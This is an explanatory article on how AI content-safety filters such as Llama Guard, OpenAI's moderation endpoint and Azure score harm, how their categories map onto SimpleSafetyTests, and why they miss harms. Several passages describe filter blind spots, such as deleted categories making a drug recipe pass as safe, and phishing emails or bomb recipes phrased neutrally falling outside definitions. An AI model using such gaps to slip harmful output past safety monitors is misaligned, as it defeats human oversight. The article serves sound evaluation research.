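AWS and Google have no category named for self-harm, even though suicide is one of the first things most people would want a chatbot filter to catch. Google's "dangerous content" category may be broad enough to include it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has no category named for hate speech, but its definitions include hate speech under "unethical acts".

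### A classifier with one score per category

Each hosted service in the table uses a classifier that its provider trained on a fixed list of categories. A developer sends the classifier a text, and it returns a score, or a level such as "medium", for each category. Either the provider's software or the developer's then compares these results with a threshold.

OpenAI gives the example of a frame from a war film. The filter scored it 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and about 0.001 for harassment. It flagged violence but not graphic violence, and one flagged category was enough to flag the whole image. The scores measure how confident the filter is that the content belongs in a category, not how bad the content is.

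Classifiers of this kind tend to be fast and cheap. Perspective typically returned a score in a tenth of a second. But a developer can't add a category to the trained list, and a score of zero can mean that the filter didn't check for that category. For example, OpenAI's filter supports only some of its categories for images. If it receives an image with no text, it returns zero for every unsupported category, including hate and illicit content.

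Some of these filters also judge a response without its context. Google Cloud says Model Armor inspects each prompt and each response independently, so it can miss an answer that is harmful only because of the question. OpenAI warns that even a good refusal can trigger a flag, because it often has to mention the harm it is refusing to help with.

### A guard model that reads its category list

Llama Guard gets its categories as part of its input. For each check, a program fills in a template with four parts:

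1. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the model's.
2. A numbered list of categories, usually with guidelines on what is acceptable in each.
3. The conversation.
4. The required form of the answer.

The guard model then writes its verdict. Like any other language model, it assigns probabilities to possible next words, so a developer can also get a numerical score from it. If it gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.7 as the first word of its answer, the score is 0.7.

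The guidelines can be stricter than a category's name suggests. In the original version, a response to a user who expressed an intent to self-harm had to include links to health resources. Inan and colleagues counted any other response as inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". Many human annotators would probably accept a kind and sensible reply without a link.

A developer can edit the list without retraining the model. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains how to replace the category descriptions with custom ones, and Inan and colleagues had some success with categories from other taxonomies. But the model still learned what counts as harm from examples that covered the categories very unevenly. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and responses to train and evaluate the first version. Of the responses, 4,292 involved criminal planning and only 96 involved self-harm.

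ShieldGemma is a variation on this design that normally checks text against one guideline at a time and outputs yes or no for whether the text violates that guideline. Checking all four of its categories therefore takes four runs, each with its own score.

According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, the newest Llama Guard in the table also checks images and keeps the MLCommons-based list. Its added category, code interpreter abuse, applies only to text.

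### A filter that reads a whole policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as a filter with no harm categories of its own. A developer writes a policy that defines the important terms, states what breaks the rules and what doesn't, and gives a few borderline examples. The model receives the policy and the text, reasons through the rules in writing, and then gives a verdict in the form the policy specifies, such as a 0 or 1, or the number of the rule that the text breaks.

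Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard both read instructions, so they differ partly in degree. But Llama Guard's training ties it to a particular taxonomy, while OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to apply whatever policy it gets. Gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, which makes it slower and more expensive than a simple classifier. Developers can read its stated reasons for a verdict, although these may not be the real ones.

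With this design, if a category is missing, the developer left it out. Someone grading responses to SimpleSafetyTests could write a policy around its five harm areas, but would first have to write the definitions the suite lacks. A ready-made filter comes with its own definitions, though they may not suit the test.

Some products combine these designs. Bedrock Guardrails has fixed categories, but customers can also write short descriptions of topics they want to block, according to Futurum Group.

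### From scores to a verdict

A filter with several category scores still has to produce one verdict. The usual rule is to take the highest score:

overall score = highest of the category scores

verdict = unsafe if the overall score reaches the threshold, otherwise safe

Inan and colleagues compared filters with different category lists by using each filter's highest category score for a text. They counted the text as flagged if any of the filter's categories flagged it, whether or not that category matched the human label.

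For example, a filter might give a phishing email scores of 0.01 for hate, 0 for sexual content, 0.04 for violence and 0 for self-harm. The overall score would be 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict would be "safe", and all four scores may be correct. If the filter also had a fraud category and the email scored 0.93 in it, the overall score would be 0.93 and the verdict would be "unsafe".

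The rule can also give a filter credit by accident. If a scammer threatens to hurt the victim's family, a filter with no fraud category may flag the message as violence. A test that scores only the final verdict would count this as a caught scam.

Adding a category can raise the highest score but never lower it. If the other scores and the threshold stay the same, a filter with a longer list catches at least as many unsafe texts, but it also raises at least as many false alarms. Suppose each category wrongly flags 1% of safe texts, and these mistakes are independent. A filter with 4 categories would flag about 4% of safe texts, and one with 13 would flag about 12%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because several categories may wrongly flag the same odd but harmless text.

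Many filters allow a separate threshold for each category. The verdict is "unsafe" if any category's score reaches its threshold. A homework helper for children might have a low threshold for sexual content and a higher one for violence, so that pupils can still read about wars. AWS also allows different settings for prompts and responses.

"High" is the strictest setting in some filters and a lenient one in others, so two researchers who both report using filters "set to high" may have used opposite settings. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, "high" blocks content even when the filter has low confidence that it is harmful. In Google's Model Armor, "high" is the most lenient setting and flags content only when the filter's confidence is very high. Microsoft's "high" is also lenient and flags only the most severe content, but Microsoft labels it the "most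 restrictive setting", which looks like a mistake.

Azure AI Content Safety rates how severe the harm in a text is, while most of the other filters score how likely the text is to be harmful. Its scale runs from 0 to 7, which Microsoft groups into safe, low, medium and high. For text models from Microsoft's catalogue that customers run as a hosted service, the default filter blocks content of medium severity and above.

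This default matters for eating disorders, which SimpleSafetyTests includes in its suicide and self-harm area. Microsoft's self-harm category also names them, so comparing categories would not reveal a difference in how the filter treats them. Microsoft rates instructions for "drastic and unhealthy weight loss" as low severity, and the default filter would let those instructions through even if it classified them as Microsoft intended.

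OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns that developers who rely on the raw scores may need to recalibrate their thresholds. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's users often chose a threshold separately for each study and did not report it.

The way researchers choose a threshold can also make a filter look better than it would in practice. For the comparison with Azure, Inan and colleagues tried severity thresholds from 1 to 6 and kept the one with the best average precision on each dataset. This favors Azure, and a customer who sets the threshold in advance would probably get worse results.

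Providers are leaving more of these choices to customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface, released in June, that returns numerical scores for severity and confidence. Developers set their own thresholds and decide whether to block a text, try again or just record the result. The interface uses the same five harm categories as before.

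### Qwen3Guard's middle label

Qwen3Guard, a guard model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in September 2025, sorts texts into safe, unsafe and "controversial". The third label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context, or which could reasonably be judged differently in different applications.

Whoever uses the filter has to decide whether "controversial" counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Suppose Qwen3Guard labels 100 responses from a chatbot, 10 as unsafe, 8 as controversial and 82 as safe. The chatbot's unsafe rate is 18% in strict mode and 10% in loose mode. Both figures are valid, but they are not comparable, so a report that gives only one should name the mode.

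A middle label such as "Controversial" is meant to identify borderline cases. A confidence threshold can't do this very well, because a score of 0.5 could mean either that the text is borderline or that the filter can't interpret it. The middle label doesn't help with harms outside the filter's taxonomy, however, because it describes uncertainty about where to draw the line, not about whether the taxonomy covers the subject.

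### What happens when someone removes a category

Llama Guard reads its categories from the prompt, so shortening the list seems a simple way to adapt it. A legal advice service, for example, might remove the specialised advice category so that the filter stops flagging its ordinary answers. Inan and colleagues used two training methods to teach the model to judge a text only by the categories in the prompt.

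First, they removed random categories that the example did not violate and kept the original label, which taught the model to handle lists of different lengths. Second, they removed every category that the example did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the order of the categories so that the model could not memorise which number went with which harm.

For a response that explains how to make an illegal drug, the training examples could look like this:

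| Categories in the prompt | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|
| All six | Unsafe: regulated or controlled substances |
| Five, without sexual content | Unsafe: regulated or controlled substances |
| Five, without regulated or controlled substances | Safe |

The response is identical in all three rows. In the last row, the model learns to call a drug recipe safe because no category on the list covers it. That is reasonable for a company whose policy allows the content. For someone grading a safety test, though, "safe" can mean either that the response is harmless or that it is harmful in a way the list leaves out. Llama Guard has no third verdict for harm outside the list, so counting the verdicts doesn't separate the two cases.

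Without the drugs category, the broad category of criminal planning may not catch the drug recipe, even though its guidelines cover miscellaneous crimes that fit no other category. Inan and colleagues labelled such examples under drugs, and the second method removes only the violated categories. Criminal planning could therefore still be on the list when the model learned to answer "safe". This suggests that a residual category does not reliably catch harms whose own category has been deleted.

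Some evidence suggests that the training worked. Inan and colleagues tested the model with one category at a time in the prompt and counted every other kind of harm as safe. For responses, the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from 0.716 for weapons to 0.943 for self-harm. The model must have ignored unlisted harms fairly often to do that well. These figures also reflect mistakes on the listed category, and the self-harm figure is based on only about 24 harmful responses because the test used a quarter of the labelled data.

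Later versions of Llama Guard also take their category list from the prompt, so deleting a category probably has a similar effect. Some of the newer categories are broad, so a deletion can remove more than the user intended. For example, a user who deletes nonviolent crimes to avoid false alarms about shoplifting would also remove fraud, drug offences and hacking from the list.

Switching off a category in a fixed classifier has much the same result. The filter no longer counts that score, and the text passes unless another category flags it. In both cases, a shorter list suits a product whose owner has decided to allow the content. A grader's list, however, should cover at least the harms in the test suite. If it doesn't, responses to tests for the missing harms should be labelled "not judged" rather than "safe".

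## Matching a suite's harm areas to a filter's categories

Checking whether a filter's categories cover the harms in a test suite requires comparing the definitions of the categories with those of the suite's harm areas. The results can be recorded in a crosswalk, a table that lists each harm area with the corresponding filter category, if there is one. SimpleSafetyTests has 5 harm areas and OpenAI's current filter has 13 categories, so there are 65 possible pairs. Most are obviously unrelated, and nearly all the work is in comparing the few that might match.

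### Making a crosswalk

In 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published a guide to mapping one document to another. It covers cybersecurity and privacy standards, but matching a suite's harm areas to a filter's categories poses the same problem, because different people wrote the two documents and some of the terms sound alike. People often make such mappings without giving their purpose or assumptions, so users have to guess what a match means. NIST therefore advises writing down who the mapping is for, why they need it, what it compares, in which direction it runs and how exhaustive it is.

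Llama Guard's nonviolent crimes category covers all scams, so someone grading a test can match the harm area of scams to that category. Someone reading the filter's output cannot tell from the category alone that it flagged a scam, because the flag could equally be about theft or drugs.

Whoever does the matching must also choose whether to match whole categories or individual prompts. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of the dangerous content that safety training hides inside models, assigns each category from older test suites to one of eight kinds of harm, according to how the harm works or whom it affects. Every prompt gets the same assignment as its category. This is quick and consistent, but a prompt that fit poorly in its old category may fit even worse in its new one.

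Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Omni-UBench* to build a benchmark from 37 sources. They mapped a source's labels directly where its categories were clear and compatible with their own. Where a category spanned multiple risks or the labels conflicted, several language models relabelled each item, and people corrected the items on which the models disagreed. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels its data instead, because direct mapping "introduces mismatch and noise".

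### Five possible relations

The simplest crosswalk records only which categories are related, and a better one also records how. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* lists five types, borrowed from set theory, that are easy to apply to harm categories.

| Filter category compared with harm area | Example | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| Same | OpenAI's self-harm and the suicide area of SimpleSafetyTests | The filter covers the area |
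| Broader | Llama Guard 3's nonviolent crimes and scams | The filter covers the area, but a flag doesn't identify a scam |
| Narrower | Llama Guard 3's child sexual exploitation and child abuse of every kind | The filter covers part of the area |
| Overlapping | Azure's violence, which includes weapons, and illegal items | The filter covers guns but not drugs |
| None | Any Azure category and scams | Coverage gap |

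A filter category that is broader than the suite's harm area matters little if the grader only needs a safe or unsafe verdict. Narrower and overlapping categories cause more trouble because they leave part of the area uncovered, which is easy to overlook when the crosswalk has an entry for that area. Sometimes several narrow categories together cover an area. For example, Llama Guard's original categories for weapons and drugs cover most of what "illegal items" suggests.

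*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small filter with seven categories based on the AILuminate hazards. Its crosswalk records how matched categories relate. The row for harmful advice reads "superset of S6" because the filter's category covers specialised advice (S6) and other harm that reaches people through advice.

### When the names match

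Two categories with the same name and subject can still differ in which content they classify as unsafe. Inan and colleagues point out that such differences could remain "even if two taxonomies were perfectly aligned".

OpenAI and Llama Guard, for example, define violence differently. OpenAI's category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, while Llama Guard's original definition covers statements that encourage violence or could help people plan it. A newspaper report of a stabbing therefore fits only OpenAI's definition. A dry list of ways to injure somebody fits Llama Guard's, but it arguably doesn't depict anything, so it may fall outside OpenAI's.

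Sexual content has the same problem. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a test of safety filters in four languages used in Singapore. Its sexual category has two levels. The milder one covers material unsuitable for minors, and one example is a suggestion to talk about how condoms work. OpenAI's definition of sexual content explicitly excludes sex education. The RabakBench crosswalk still matches OpenAI's sexual category to both levels, so the OpenAI filter could be marked wrong for allowing something its own definition permits.

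Two lists can also draw the line between harmful categories differently. OpenAI's hate category includes attacks based on sexual orientation. RabakBench's eight protected traits, taken from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, do not include sexuality, so a slur against gay people counts as an insult rather than hate. Both lists treat the slur as unsafe, so the difference affects only the scores for individual categories.

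### The published crosswalk for SimpleSafetyTests

Vidgen and colleagues tested five filters and published a crosswalk that matches harm areas to the filters' categories. One of the filters, their own instruction to GPT-4, had no categories. Another was a moderation prompt from the French company Mistral, used to make a language model sort text into 13 classes.

| Harm area | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Perspective | Mistral prompt |
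|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | Sexual/minors | None | None | Child abuse |
| Illegal items | None | None | None | Illegal activity |
| Physical harm | Violence | Violence and hate | None | Physical harm |
| Scams and fraud | None | Criminal planning | None | Fraud |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Self-harm | None | None | Physical harm |

Half of the 20 cells are empty. The others list category names without showing how the categories relate, so a close match looks the same as a loose one.

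In the OpenAI column, self-harm is the closest match, at least under the current definition, which mentions eating disorders. The category for sexual content involving minors fits the subject of the two child abuse prompts that Vidgen and colleagues print, but it would not cover beating or neglect. Violence is the loosest match. If the January 2024 filter used the current definition, a recipe for a bomb might not count, because it gives instructions and depicts no violence. This may be one reason the filter did so badly on physical harm. The two empty cells were correct at the time, because OpenAI did not add its "illicit" categories until later that year.

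Mistral's prompt has a category for every harm area in the suite, though "physical harm" matches two areas because its description includes self-harm. Its "illegal activity" category seems much broader than the suite's "illegal items" area. Although the prompt covers every area, it had the lowest overall accuracy of the five filters.

Perspective has no entries, although one of its scores is for threats. Chua and colleagues match that score to violence in their own crosswalk. Both decisions are reasonable, because RabakBench's violence category is for text that threatens or glorifies violence, whereas the physical harm prompts in SimpleSafetyTests mostly seem to ask for help causing it.

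"Criminal planning" in the Llama Guard column is a sensible match for scams, since it covers help with miscellaneous crimes. "Violence and hate" only partly matches physical harm, because it includes slurs and because weapons had a separate category. Leaving three cells empty is harder to justify.

### Three categories or six

Vidgen and colleagues describe Llama Guard as having three classes of harm. Inan and colleagues list six, including weapons, drugs and self-harm.

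At least two of the empty cells should therefore have entries. The sample prompts for illegal items are about drugs and guns, and Llama Guard had a category for each. The suite's suicide area matches Llama Guard's suicide and self-harm category, although Llama Guard's guidelines don't mention eating disorders. The child abuse cell could also have a partial match, because Llama Guard's definition of sexual content covers encouraging someone "who could be underage" to engage in sex acts. With these corrections, Llama Guard goes from two matched areas to five, counting the partial match.

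The number three may come from an example prompt that Inan and colleagues print to show what Llama Guard receives as input. The prompt lists only three categories: violence and hate, sexual content, and criminal planning. Both categories in the crosswalk are among them. Vidgen and colleagues don't explain where they got the number, so this link is an inference.

If the mistake is only in the table and Llama Guard ran with all six categories, its scores are valid. If it ran with three, its instructions didn't cover drugs, weapons or self-harm, and it had been trained to label unlisted harms safe. It flagged just 1% of the unsafe responses about suicide, which is surprisingly low for a filter that did well on self-harm in Meta's own test. The low score is consistent with a shortened list but doesn't prove that one was used, because the two tests used different responses.

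### Judgement calls in two later crosswalks

In RabakBench, Chua and colleagues sort harm into six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and all other misconduct. They tested 13 filters and had to map the categories of 11 to these six. WildGuard needed no mapping because it outputs a single harmfulness label, and gpt-oss-safeguard needed none because it could use the RabakBench categories as its policy.

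In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), much the same team, mapped both filters and test suites to these six categories for their own filter. They had to place child abuse several times and did not always place it the same way.

| Source | Category | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | Child abuse | Misconduct |
| BeaverTails, a set of labelled questions and answers | Child abuse | Misconduct |
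| OpenAI's test set for moderation | Sexual content involving minors | Sexual |
| OpenAI's filter | Sexual/minors | Sexual |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | Child sexual exploitation | Sexual and misconduct |

Each row makes sense by itself, since "child abuse" need not be sexual and OpenAI's wording is explicitly sexual. But when the suite and the filter come from different rows, scoring by category can mark a correct flag as wrong. Suppose a model gives an unsafe answer to a SimpleSafetyTests prompt about child sexual abuse, and OpenAI's filter correctly flags it as sexual content involving minors. The expected label is misconduct and the filter's label is sexual, so the filter gets no credit unless it also flags the answer under another category. Llama Guard gets credit because its category maps to both misconduct and sexual.

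A third of the SimpleSafetyTests prompts that Tan and colleagues assign to misconduct are about child abuse. Across all the misconduct prompts, OpenAI's filter scored 56 out of 100 and Llama Guard 4 scored 84. Some of that gap may come from how Tan and colleagues matched harm areas to categories.

*HoloAegis* (2026) maps the 14 BeaverTails categories to four broad domains and puts child abuse under sexual content. The two mappings also differ on terrorism, which *HoloAegis* puts under violence and Tan and colleagues put under misconduct. "Hate speech, offensive language" goes under hate and harassment in *HoloAegis* and under insults in Tan and colleagues' mapping. *HoloAegis* leaves controversial political topics unmapped, on the grounds that they mark a sensitive subject rather than a harm, while Tan and colleagues count them as mild misconduct.

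Mapping everything to a third list can also create unintended matches. Tan and colleagues map Azure's violence category to "Violence or Misconduct", presumably because it includes weapons, and they map scams in SimpleSafetyTests to the same label. A reader who combined the two mappings would conclude that Azure's violence category covers fraud, which it does not. Tan and colleagues give Azure no separate score for violence or misconduct, so the false match does not appear in their results by category. Only a direct comparison can show whether two categories with the same label in the third list have anything in common.

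Tan and colleagues also handle the suicide prompts in SimpleSafetyTests oddly. They treat the split between questions and instructions as a difference in severity, classing questions as "ideation" and instructions as the more serious "action or suicide". But one of the sample questions asks for the easiest method of suicide, and it is hard to see why that would be less serious than an instruction to describe a method of self-injury.

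Chua and colleagues acknowledge that mapping categories is "inherently non-trivial" and expect some imprecision. They publish every mapping, so anyone can check their decisions. They also rely mainly on overall safe or unsafe verdicts, which are less sensitive to the mapping.

### A worked example with two current filters

OpenAI publishes definitions for its 13 categories. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) prints short definitions for Llama Guard 3, taken from the version that also accepts images. The mapping below uses both sets of definitions and the ten sample prompts that Vidgen and colleagues print. A question mark means that at least one kind of prompt in the harm area may fall outside the categories named.

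| Harm area | OpenAI's filter | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Self-harm and its two subcategories: same (?) | Suicide and self-harm: same (?) |
| Physical harm | Violent illicit, violence: overlapping (?) | Violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons: overlapping (?) |
| Illegal items | Illicit, violent illicit: overlapping (?) | Nonviolent crimes: overlapping (?) |
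| Scams and fraud | Illicit: overlapping (?) | Nonviolent crimes: broader |
| Child abuse | Sexual/minors, with illicit for some prompts: overlapping (?) | Child sexual exploitation, with violent crimes for beatings: overlapping (?) |

Only one cell has no question mark. Llama Guard's nonviolent crimes include financial and cyber crimes, which takes in Ponzi schemes and phishing.

Some prompts in the suicide row don't clearly fit either filter's definition, although the row looks like the easiest to match because both definitions mention suicide, self-injury and eating disorders. In these prompts, the user wants help hiding self-harm, such as an excuse for injuries, and an excuse doesn't encourage self-harm or explain how to do it.

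In OpenAI's list, "violent illicit" matches physical harm better than "violence" does, because it covers advice and most answers to the sample prompts would be advice. However, the advice must be on illicit acts and also refer to violence or to getting a weapon. A bomb recipe written like a chemistry exercise might refer to neither, so the category might not cover it. Llama Guard's list has the same problem with small bombs as AILuminate's, and its definition of violent crimes refers to violence, not devices. The definition also specifies "unlawful" violence, so it might not cover an answer about how to hurt someone that is written as self-defence advice, which is not unlawful. Human annotators might still mark that answer as unsafe because of the question it responds to.

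The third area's full name is "illegal and highly regulated items". Both filters should cover black-market guns and illegal drugs. Advice on getting a legal but tightly controlled item, such as a prescription medicine, may not involve a crime.

Scams are the harm area least certain to match a category in OpenAI's filter. The filter's illicit category covers advice and instructions, but a finished phishing email is a tool for the scam and contains neither. The other sample prompt asks whether to start a Ponzi scheme, and answering "yes" gives encouragement but no instructions. Both responses are unsafe by the suite's standard but fall outside a literal reading of the filter's definition. The filter may still flag them, because a trained classifier learns from examples and not only from the documented definition.

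One of the child abuse prompts asks for a link to abuse images. A reply that contains only a link is not sexual content, so it fits OpenAI's illicit category better than the one for sexual content involving minors. Llama Guard's definition includes content "describing or enabling" child sexual abuse, so it covers the link. A prompt about beating a child would fall under a different category in both filters.

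Neither column has an empty cell, whereas OpenAI's filter had two empty cells in the 2024 crosswalk. The remaining doubts are about particular prompts, and reading all 100 could settle many of them.

### Three ways to score a filter

OpenAI researchers had earlier compared filters by matching categories where they could and accepting that the match was only partial. Inan and colleagues object that some categories have no clear counterpart, that other matches are subjective, and that boundaries differ even where the categories agree. They use three other methods instead.

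The simplest uses a filter's highest category score, whichever category it comes from:

sensitivity = unsafe items flagged ÷ all unsafe items

false-alarm rate = benign items flagged ÷ all benign items

Another method takes one harm at a time and treats everything else as a negative, including other kinds of harm. If a guard model reads its category list from the prompt, the list contains only that harm.

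sensitivity for k = items of harm k flagged for k ÷ all items of harm k

false-alarm rate for k = other items flagged for k ÷ (benign items + items of other harms)

The last method also tests one harm at a time but leaves out examples of the other harms. Inan and colleagues use it for filters with fixed categories, where it is not straightforward to decide which of the filter's scores corresponds to the harm being tested.

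sensitivity for k = items of harm k flagged ÷ all items of harm k

false-alarm rate for k = benign items flagged ÷ all benign items

Suppose an invented test set has 20 unsafe responses about fraud, 80 about violence and 100 benign ones. A guard model given its full list of categories flags 10 of the fraud responses, 72 of the violent ones and 5 benign ones. Given only the fraud category, it flags the same 10 fraud responses and 5 benign ones, plus 18 violent ones that it should have ignored. Precision is the share of flagged responses that the model was right to flag.

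| Method | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any category counts | 82 of 100 (82%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 82 of 87 (94%) |
| Fraud against everything else | 10 of 20 (50%) | 23 of 180 (13%) | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| Fraud against benign items only | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 10 of 15 (67%) |

A big advantage of counting a flag from any category is that it needs no crosswalk. But the 82% figure doesn't show that the filter misses half of the fraud. Researchers also apply the rule differently. Tan and colleagues ignore flags from categories outside their six harms, such as medical advice, which requires a crosswalk. They also take their own filter's verdict from a separate safe or unsafe output instead of the highest category score. Across five test sets, that output flagged about 4% of texts that none of the filter's categories flagged.

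Scoring one harm against everything else shows whether a filter can tell harms apart, but it also penalizes a filter whose categories differ from the test set's. When Inan and colleagues scored Llama Guard this way on OpenAI's test set, its results were lower than its overall score, partly because OpenAI separates hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, and Llama Guard does not. A response that the filter correctly called unsafe could therefore count as a mistake, and the score doesn't distinguish it from a response that the filter missed entirely.

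Comparing one harm only with benign items avoids that penalty, but it leaves out items from other harm categories, which are the hardest negatives. In the invented example, this removes the 18 violent responses that the filter mistook for fraud, and precision more than doubles. Inan and colleagues warn that the results can be optimistic. They used this method for rival filters tested on taxonomies other than their own and the stricter method for Llama Guard, so the choice, if anything, favoured the rivals.

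Vidgen and colleagues counted a flag from any filter category and reported the results separately for each harm area. They did not use their crosswalk between harm areas and filter categories to calculate the scores, so correcting its Llama Guard column affects how the scores are explained but does not change them.

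## What filters miss when they have no category for a harm

A filter with no category for a harm usually misses nearly all of it. But filters also miss harms they do have categories for, so a missing category is only one of several possible causes of a miss.

### The SimpleSafetyTests filter experiment

Vidgen and colleagues ran their five filters at the end of January 2024 on all 3,000 responses, of which the annotators had labelled 608 unsafe and 2,392 safe. Llama Guard, Mistral's moderation prompt and the team's own GPT-4 prompt each classified responses as safe or unsafe. For Perspective, the team applied a cut-off of 0.5 to the highest category score. For OpenAI's filter, they counted a response as unsafe if it was flagged in any category.

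| Filter | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses left unflagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prompt | 95% | 88% | 89% |
| Perspective | 18% | 86% | 72% |
| OpenAI's filter | 29% | 81% | 70% |
| Mistral's prompt | 75% | 38% | 45% |

Llama Guard's accuracy was similar on safe and unsafe responses, though GPT-4 did better on both.

Because 80% of the responses were safe, a filter that never flagged anything would have been more accurate overall than Perspective, OpenAI's filter and Mistral's prompt. Vidgen and colleagues call Perspective and OpenAI's filter unsuitable for grading these responses.

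Flags from those two filters were also weak evidence that a response was unsafe. Perspective flagged 18% of the unsafe responses and 14% of the safe ones. A fifth of all the responses were unsafe, so flags assigned at random would have been correct about 20% of the time. About a quarter of Perspective's flags were correct, and about 28% of those from OpenAI's filter.

One likely reason is that the filters read each response together with its prompt. Given the 100 prompts alone, Perspective flagged 34, OpenAI's filter 43, Llama Guard 66 and Mistral's prompt 89. A filter that reacts to the wording of the prompt will flag a refusal as readily as a harmful answer.

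### Results by harm area

The table compares some of the results with the categories each filter had. For Llama Guard it uses Meta's own list of six.

| Filter | Harm area | Relevant category | Unsafe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's filter | Illegal items | None | 0% |
| OpenAI's filter | Scams and fraud | None | 4% |
| OpenAI's filter | Physical harm | Violence | 0% |
| Perspective | Illegal items | None | 1% |
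| Perspective | Physical harm | None | 0% |
| Llama Guard | Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Suicide and self-harm | 1% |
| Mistral's prompt | Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Physical harm, which includes self-harm | 57% |

All four rows without a category are at or near zero. GPT-4, whose prompt listed no categories, was the most accurate in every harm area, with accuracy from 83% to 91%.

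OpenAI's filter did much better where its categories were a close match. It caught about 176 of the 608 unsafe responses overall. Almost none of those were in the three areas in the table, so nearly all of them must have come from child abuse and suicide. Those two areas had about 235 unsafe responses, which means the filter caught roughly 70% to 75% of them. This is fairly strong evidence that coverage matters, because both results come from the same filter and the same models' responses.

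Mismatched categories don't explain the zero for physical harm or Llama Guard's 1% for suicide. Vidgen and colleagues also say that the mismatch does not fully explain the results.

### Meta's test of the same filters

Inan and colleagues had tested Llama Guard, OpenAI's filter and Perspective on Meta's own labelled data a few weeks earlier, scoring each harm separately by the area under the precision-recall curve. A filter that ranks texts at random gets a score roughly equal to the share of harmful texts. For OpenAI's filter and Perspective, they compared each harm with benign texts only, so Meta's published counts give an estimate of what random ranking would score.

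| Harm in the response | Chance | OpenAI's filter | Perspective | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 0.23 | 0.725 | 0.558 | 0.835 |
| Sexual content | 0.05 | 0.258 | 0.161 | 0.787 |
| Criminal planning | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.501 | 0.933 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.03 | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.716 |
| Regulated or controlled substances | 0.08 | 0.067 | 0.096 | 0.922 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.01 | 0.666 | 0.093 | 0.943 |

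OpenAI's filter had no category for weapons or drugs, and it scored close to chance on both. On weapons prompts it scored 0.035, where chance was about 0.02. It scored far above chance on self-harm, for which it had three categories. Llama Guard's scores are not quite comparable, because Inan and colleagues used a stricter method for it and tested it on the taxonomy it was trained on.

The table has no column for Azure's filter because the filter returned no probabilities, but Inan and colleagues report its sensitivity. It flagged 47% of the responses about weapons and 6% of those about drugs. Microsoft's current definition of violence includes weapons, while none of its four categories covers drugs. If the 2023 definitions were similar, the higher rate for weapons is what one would expect.

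Sexual content is an exception. OpenAI's filter had a category for it and still scored only 0.258.

### Other possible causes

At least four other things can make a filter miss harm:

- The threshold is too high, so harmful texts with middling scores pass.
- The filter has the category but defines it differently from the test suite.
- The filter saw too few examples of the harm in training.
- The filter reacts to hostile wording, while the harm is in the help that a polite answer gives.

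These can act together, and the published results can't always separate them. They do rule some explanations out for particular filters.

### Thresholds

OpenAI's flags use a different threshold for each category. When Vidgen and colleagues replaced these thresholds with a cut-off of 0.5 for every category, sensitivity rose from 29% to 39% and specificity fell from 81% to 77%. The filter caught about 60 more unsafe responses and raised about 95 more false alarms. OpenAI's thresholds therefore caused some of the misses, but the filter still missed 61% of the unsafe responses after the change.

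Lowering the threshold further would not help with a harm that the scores don't track. In Meta's test, OpenAI's filter ranked responses about drugs no better than chance. A lower threshold would catch more drug advice, but it would also flag benign responses at about the same rate.

Vidgen and colleagues suggest that a different cut-off might help Llama Guard on suicide. This is possible, since Llama Guard flagged none of the safe responses in that area, which leaves room for some false alarms. But their results can't confirm it, because a label of safe or unsafe doesn't show how close a response was to the cut-off.

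### Boundary differences

A boundary difference is a good explanation for OpenAI's zero on physical harm, because the violence category covers depictions of violence rather than advice.

Two other results support this. The filter scored 0.725 on violence and hate in Meta's test, so it could recognise at least some harmful text of that kind. OpenAI later added a category for violent illicit advice. When Waibl and colleagues tested the newer filter for BELLS-O, it flagged 95% of prompts and 93% of responses about physical harm. However, that test used different texts and OpenAI had also changed the underlying model, so the new category may not be the only reason for the high rates.

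Llama Guard flagged almost none of the unsafe responses about suicide and none of the safe ones. A difference in where Meta and the annotators drew the category's boundary would lead to the opposite error, because Meta's strict rule about linking to health resources would make the filter flag too much, including some replies the annotators had labelled safe.

### Few training examples

Only about 72 of Meta's labelled responses about self-harm went into training, and it would be natural to blame the 1% on this shortage.

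Meta's own test doesn't support that. Of the six categories, Llama Guard scored highest on self-harm and lowest on weapons, which had more than twice as many examples. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 75% of the self-harm responses, probably 18 out of 24. With so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%, but even the low end is far above 1%.

The shortage could still matter indirectly. Meta's training and test texts came from the same set of Anthropic prompts, with answers from a Llama model. A filter trained on 72 examples might do well on similar texts and badly on answers from 15 other models. I expect this would lower the detection rate quite a bit, but not to almost zero.

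The published crosswalk contains hints of a shortened category list, which would be a simpler explanation because it would account for Llama Guard passing nearly everything about suicide, safe or unsafe.

### Hostile wording and harmful help

An answer about buying a gun can be clear without being rude, which fits Perspective's scores of 0% on physical harm and 1% on illegal items.

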